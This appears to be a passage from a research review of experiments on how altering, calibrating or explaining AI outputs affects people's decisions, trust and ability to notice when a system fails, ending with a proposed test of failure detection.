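*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) provides the best evidence for altering outputs. Participants did four tasks: identifying the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in a Reddit comment, and a person's income level from census details. Each task had 32 questions with two possible answers. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the "AI" advice marked on the same scale, and could then move their own mark. They knew that the advice was right about 80% of the time, but nobody told them whether it was right on a particular question. The advice was actually the average answer of earlier participants.

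In a first round with 246 people, accuracy was between 64% and 73% before the advice, depending on the task, and between 74% and 77% after it. Someone who had just copied the advice would have scored about 80%, so people gave it too little weight.

Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a model on these responses to predict when people would change their answers and by how much. They then used it to choose the two numbers α and β in a formula for the displayed confidence:

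displayed log-odds = α × raw log-odds + β

where the log-odds are those of the answer that the advice favours. The formula never changes which answer that is. With α and β both set to 1, for example, a confidence of 55% becomes 77%, 70% becomes 86% and 90% becomes 96%. The β that the researchers found best was large, so even advice that was barely better than a coin flip looked fairly confident.

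They tested the formula on 50 new people in the US for each task, choosing at random who saw the altered confidence. The formula improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. They then repeated two of the tasks with 50 people each in the UK. The table shows the difference between people who saw the altered confidence and people who saw the original.

| Task | Accuracy of the advice | Change in final accuracy | Change in how often people revised their answer |
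|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 90% | +8.5 points | +10.1 points |
| Cities | 87% | +1.7 points | +16.9 points |
| Both | 89% | +5.2 points | +14.3 points |

Each group had only about 25 people, so the figures for single tasks are imprecise, but the improvement in the combined US and UK data was statistically significant. The advice was also better than most people's own answers, so almost anything that made people follow it more would have helped, just as overstating a small chance of rain can help viewers who would otherwise ignore it.

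Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that the altered confidence can mislead people and say the method is not currently suitable for practical use. They didn't test experts, such as doctors making clinical decisions. They also assumed that people's behaviour stays the same, but someone who uses such a system for months may learn that a displayed 86% means 70% and discount it.

### Matching an AI's confidence to a person's

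An operator can also adjust an AI's stated confidence without making it less accurate. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested this with an online card game. A player sees 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guesses the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. The player then sees an AI's estimate of the chance that the card is red, and can change the guess. After each of the 24 rounds, the player sees the drawn card.

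The AI's estimates were calibrated, but that doesn't guarantee that a player can combine them sensibly with their own confidence. Most people assume that red is more likely when they and the AI are both more confident in it. If the card is actually red 80% of the time when both are fairly confident, but only 60% of the time when both are very confident, a player who relies on this assumption will make avoidable mistakes. The researchers call the largest such drop in probability, here 0.20, the maximum alignment error.

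Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first varied this error by choosing which cards players saw. In the group with the largest error, players tended to see too few red cards when the pile had more red than the AI's estimate implied, and too many when it had less. Players in the two groups with smaller errors recovered from a wrong first guess 15 or 16 percentage points more often, but did 1 or 2 points worse when their first guess was right. These differences came from changing the cards, so they aren't evidence for changing the AI's estimate.

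The researchers tested this directly with a fourth group, who saw the same misleading selection of cards as the worst group but were shown an adjusted AI estimate. The adjustment was based on games played by 302 other people. The researchers grouped these games by the player's initial confidence and the AI's estimate, then replaced each estimate with the average share of red cards in similar games. For example, if the AI estimated 60% red and the player was almost sure of black, but the piles in similar games had averaged 70% red, the player would see 70%.

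The maximum alignment error fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and players chose the better colour about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this was strong when the first guess was right and weak when it was wrong. The effect is small for an experiment that recruited 703 people, though the researchers expect a finer adjustment to help more. A follow-up, *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026), suggests that when the two kinds of confidence match well, it also takes less experience to learn the best way to combine them.

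### Mistakes that look unreasonable

Operators can lose users when their AI gives odd outputs. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, measured this with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. They showed 905 current or expecting parents five real conversations. Everyone saw the same three useful answers, followed by two useless ones. The researchers randomly assigned each parent to see either mistakes that a person might plausibly make or stranger ones. In their hypothetical example, someone asks which car seat to buy. Advice on where to install the seat is a reasonable mistake, and advice on baby food is an unreasonable one. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless.

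| | After reasonable mistakes | After unreasonable mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles | 49% | 39% |
| Used the chatbot within three weeks | 3.3% | 1.3% |

Trust also fell 75% more after the unreasonable mistakes. The figures for later use represent only about 15 and 6 people, so the difference in link choices is stronger evidence.

Dreyfuss and Raux argue that parents judged the chatbot, Dewey, as they would judge a person. A person who answers a question about car seats with advice on baby food is probably incompetent, but Dewey made such mistakes and was still highly accurate overall. In the trust calculation, a surprising report lowers trust because bad systems give such reports more often than good ones. If good systems make strange mistakes nearly as often as bad ones, a strange mistake should hardly lower trust.

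The experiment used real mistakes, so it doesn't directly test how people react to correct outputs that look wrong. People who can't check an odd output would probably assume it was a mistake and react similarly. That gives an operator a reason to remove strange answers and leave ordinary mistakes in, which could win users without making the remaining answers any more reliable.

Another of their experiments suggests that a better remedy is to change how the AI is presented, which improved people's decisions without hiding any of the AI's results. People chose repeatedly whether to give maths problems to a human or to ChatGPT, and saw whether each choice succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while ChatGPT solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use humans for the easy problems and ChatGPT for the hard ones. After 60 choices, 73% of people settled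 on this policy if the researchers presented the AI as a "black box", compared with 55% if it had a name and other human touches.

### Checking a model that is usually right

Trusting a system too much also causes problems. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People answered alone, then questioned an older OpenAI model, then gave a final answer. They knew the model was usually but not always right. When the researchers tested the model beforehand, it answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

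People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time after using the model, still below the model's 75%. On average, their odds on the model's answer rose about 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong. They could partly tell right answers from wrong ones, but a wrong answer still usually moved them towards it.

People who resisted wrong answers often did so by finding contradictions. The model had answered one question wrongly for each of the 192 people, and 72 of them still finished with the right answer. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or both. An operator who made the model's answers consistent before displaying them, as in the repaired forecasts, would remove some of these clues.

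Recchia and colleagues also showed half the participants the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. These participants moved less towards the model's answer and were right more often when it was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Their overall accuracy was not significantly better (73% vs. 69%), and their final probabilities had a worse Brier score (0.376 vs. 0.329). Showing both sides seems to have made people better at catching the model's mistakes but less willing to rely on its correct answers.

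In a second study, people who researched GPT-4's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. This problem may get harder as models become more accurate. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier, more optimistic experiment and concluded that people had probably done well because they had knowledge the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

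### Explanations that fit what people believe

A language model's wrong answer can be more convincing when it comes with a good explanation. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn that persuasive explanations may make people worse at detecting mistakes. They cite two 2026 studies, by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, in which people often found explanations persuasive even though the model's answer was wrong.

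Making explanations more human-like can also make them less accurate. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to explain a decision by editing the input so that the decision would change. When a prompt guided the models with rationales, their edits were smaller and closer to human reasoning, but less faithful to what changed the models' decisions.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that people predicted a model's answers to follow-up questions more accurately when they could read its explanations. How much the explanations helped depended strongly on how the researchers constructed those questions.

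Two groups have argued for explanations that fit what users know and believe. One of them, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025), interviewed six nursing staff and six AI experts for *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, which a journal accepted in September 2026. The nursing staff wanted practical explanations tied to the patient in front of them, or only the conclusion on busy shifts. The researchers therefore propose systems that explain why a recommendation makes sense to the user, and tools that show developers how the model reached it.

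Meske and colleagues require a plausible explanation to also be true, consistent with professional knowledge and faithful to the model or evidence it describes. It may sometimes leave out detail, but it must never give a reason the model didn't use, so a hospital could not invent a reason for an asthma patient's low predicted risk. It is less clear whether the hospital could leave asthma off the list of factors, because the researchers let medical experts and the hospital decide which factors must always appear.

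*SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) argues that explanations should be simple, quick to understand and consistent with users' beliefs. Its software explains an image classifier's label, such as "happy", by turning the photo of a face into a sketch. It adjusts the lines so that the sketch resembles both the photo and the predicted label. If the classifier labels an angry face "happy", the adjustment will tend to make the sketch look happier than the face, so someone who sees only the sketch is more likely to accept the mistake.

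### How removing information can help

Post-processing can't add information about the raw output. If an operator calculates the displayed value from the raw output with a fixed formula, anyone who has the raw output and the formula can calculate the displayed value too. A reader with unlimited time and skill can therefore make any decision from the raw output that they could make from the displayed value, and can never do better with the displayed value alone. If the reader can't undo the change, as with clipping, some decisions they could make from the raw output can't be made from the displayed value.

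An operator can add information from elsewhere. In the card game, the adjusted number was based on the AI's estimate, the player's confidence and the results of past games. It could therefore be a better guide to the card than the AI's original estimate, but it couldn't provide any more information about that estimate.

Real readers have limited time, so showing them less information can help. Suppose a nurse has ten seconds to decide whether to call a doctor. One screen lists 46 risk terms that the nurse must add up, and another shows "Risk 12%, above the 8% limit". The nurse can use only the second screen in that time. Filtering out false alarms can help drivers for the same reason.

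Zhang and colleagues asked 176 people to name the expression in images shown very briefly. When the image appeared for 33 milliseconds, people's answers matched the classifier's label more often with a simple outline or a sketch than with the full photo. The outline is the clearer evidence that removing detail helps when people have too little time to use it, because it traced only the main features of the face and was made without the classifier's label.

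But overseers rarely have to decide after 33 milliseconds. In a pilot study, extra time beyond about 167 milliseconds made no significant difference, so the result may not apply to someone who has several seconds. The test also counted an answer as correct if it matched the classifier's label, even when the classifier had misread the face. It therefore measured how well an image communicated the label, not how well people could judge it.

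### Better decisions and noticing failures

An altered output can improve people's immediate decisions and still make them worse at noticing that a system has failed. Suppose a person answers 65% of two-choice questions correctly alone, a system answers 90% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. On average, they disagree on 38 out of 100 questions, with the system right on 31.5 of these and the person right on 6.5. The system's operator then raises the displayed confidence, so the person follows the system in 80% of disagreements instead of 50%.

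| | Follows the system in 50% of disagreements | Follows it in 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy while the system is right 90% of the time | 77.5% | 85% |
| Share of the system's mistakes that the person rejects | 32.5% | 13% |
| Final accuracy if the system gets worse and is right 50% of the time | 57.5% | 53% |

An experiment run only while the system worked would show an improvement of 7.5 percentage points. It would not show that the person now rejects far fewer mistakes and does worse if the system breaks, when they would be better off answering alone.

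Raising the displayed confidence also makes calibration harder to check. If the operator displays a well-calibrated model's 70% confidence as 86%, the answers marked 86% will be right only 70% of the time. An overseer who compares confidence with results will wrongly conclude that the model is overconfident. The operator can prevent this by giving whoever checks the system the raw confidence or the formula used to raise it.

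The next table separates what the studies measured.

| Study | Decisions, trust or use | Ability to notice failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vodrahalli and colleagues | Final accuracy and confidence | Not separately, because the main results combine right and wrong advice |
| Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez | How often players chose the better colour | Partly: whether players kept a good first guess, but the AI stayed calibrated |
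| Dreyfuss and Raux | Trust, choice of link and later use | No, because the mistakes were easy to see |
| Recchia and colleagues | Final accuracy | Yes: accuracy when the model was wrong |
| Hong and Roth | No | Indirectly: how well people predicted the model's answers |
| Zhang and colleagues | Speed and accuracy in reading the classifier's label | No |

Only Recchia and colleagues directly measured how well people performed when the system was wrong, and they didn't test clipped, rounded or rescaled numbers. None of these experiments altered the output of a system that later malfunctioned.

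A direct test would have two groups use the same system for several hundred questions, one with raw outputs and one with altered outputs. Partway through, the researchers would lower the system's accuracy from 90% to 60% without telling either group, then record how long each group took to report a problem or stop following the advice. They should also include some correct outputs that look wrong and count how often each group reports these as faults, because a group that distrusts everything would detect the failure quickly but be of little use as overseers.
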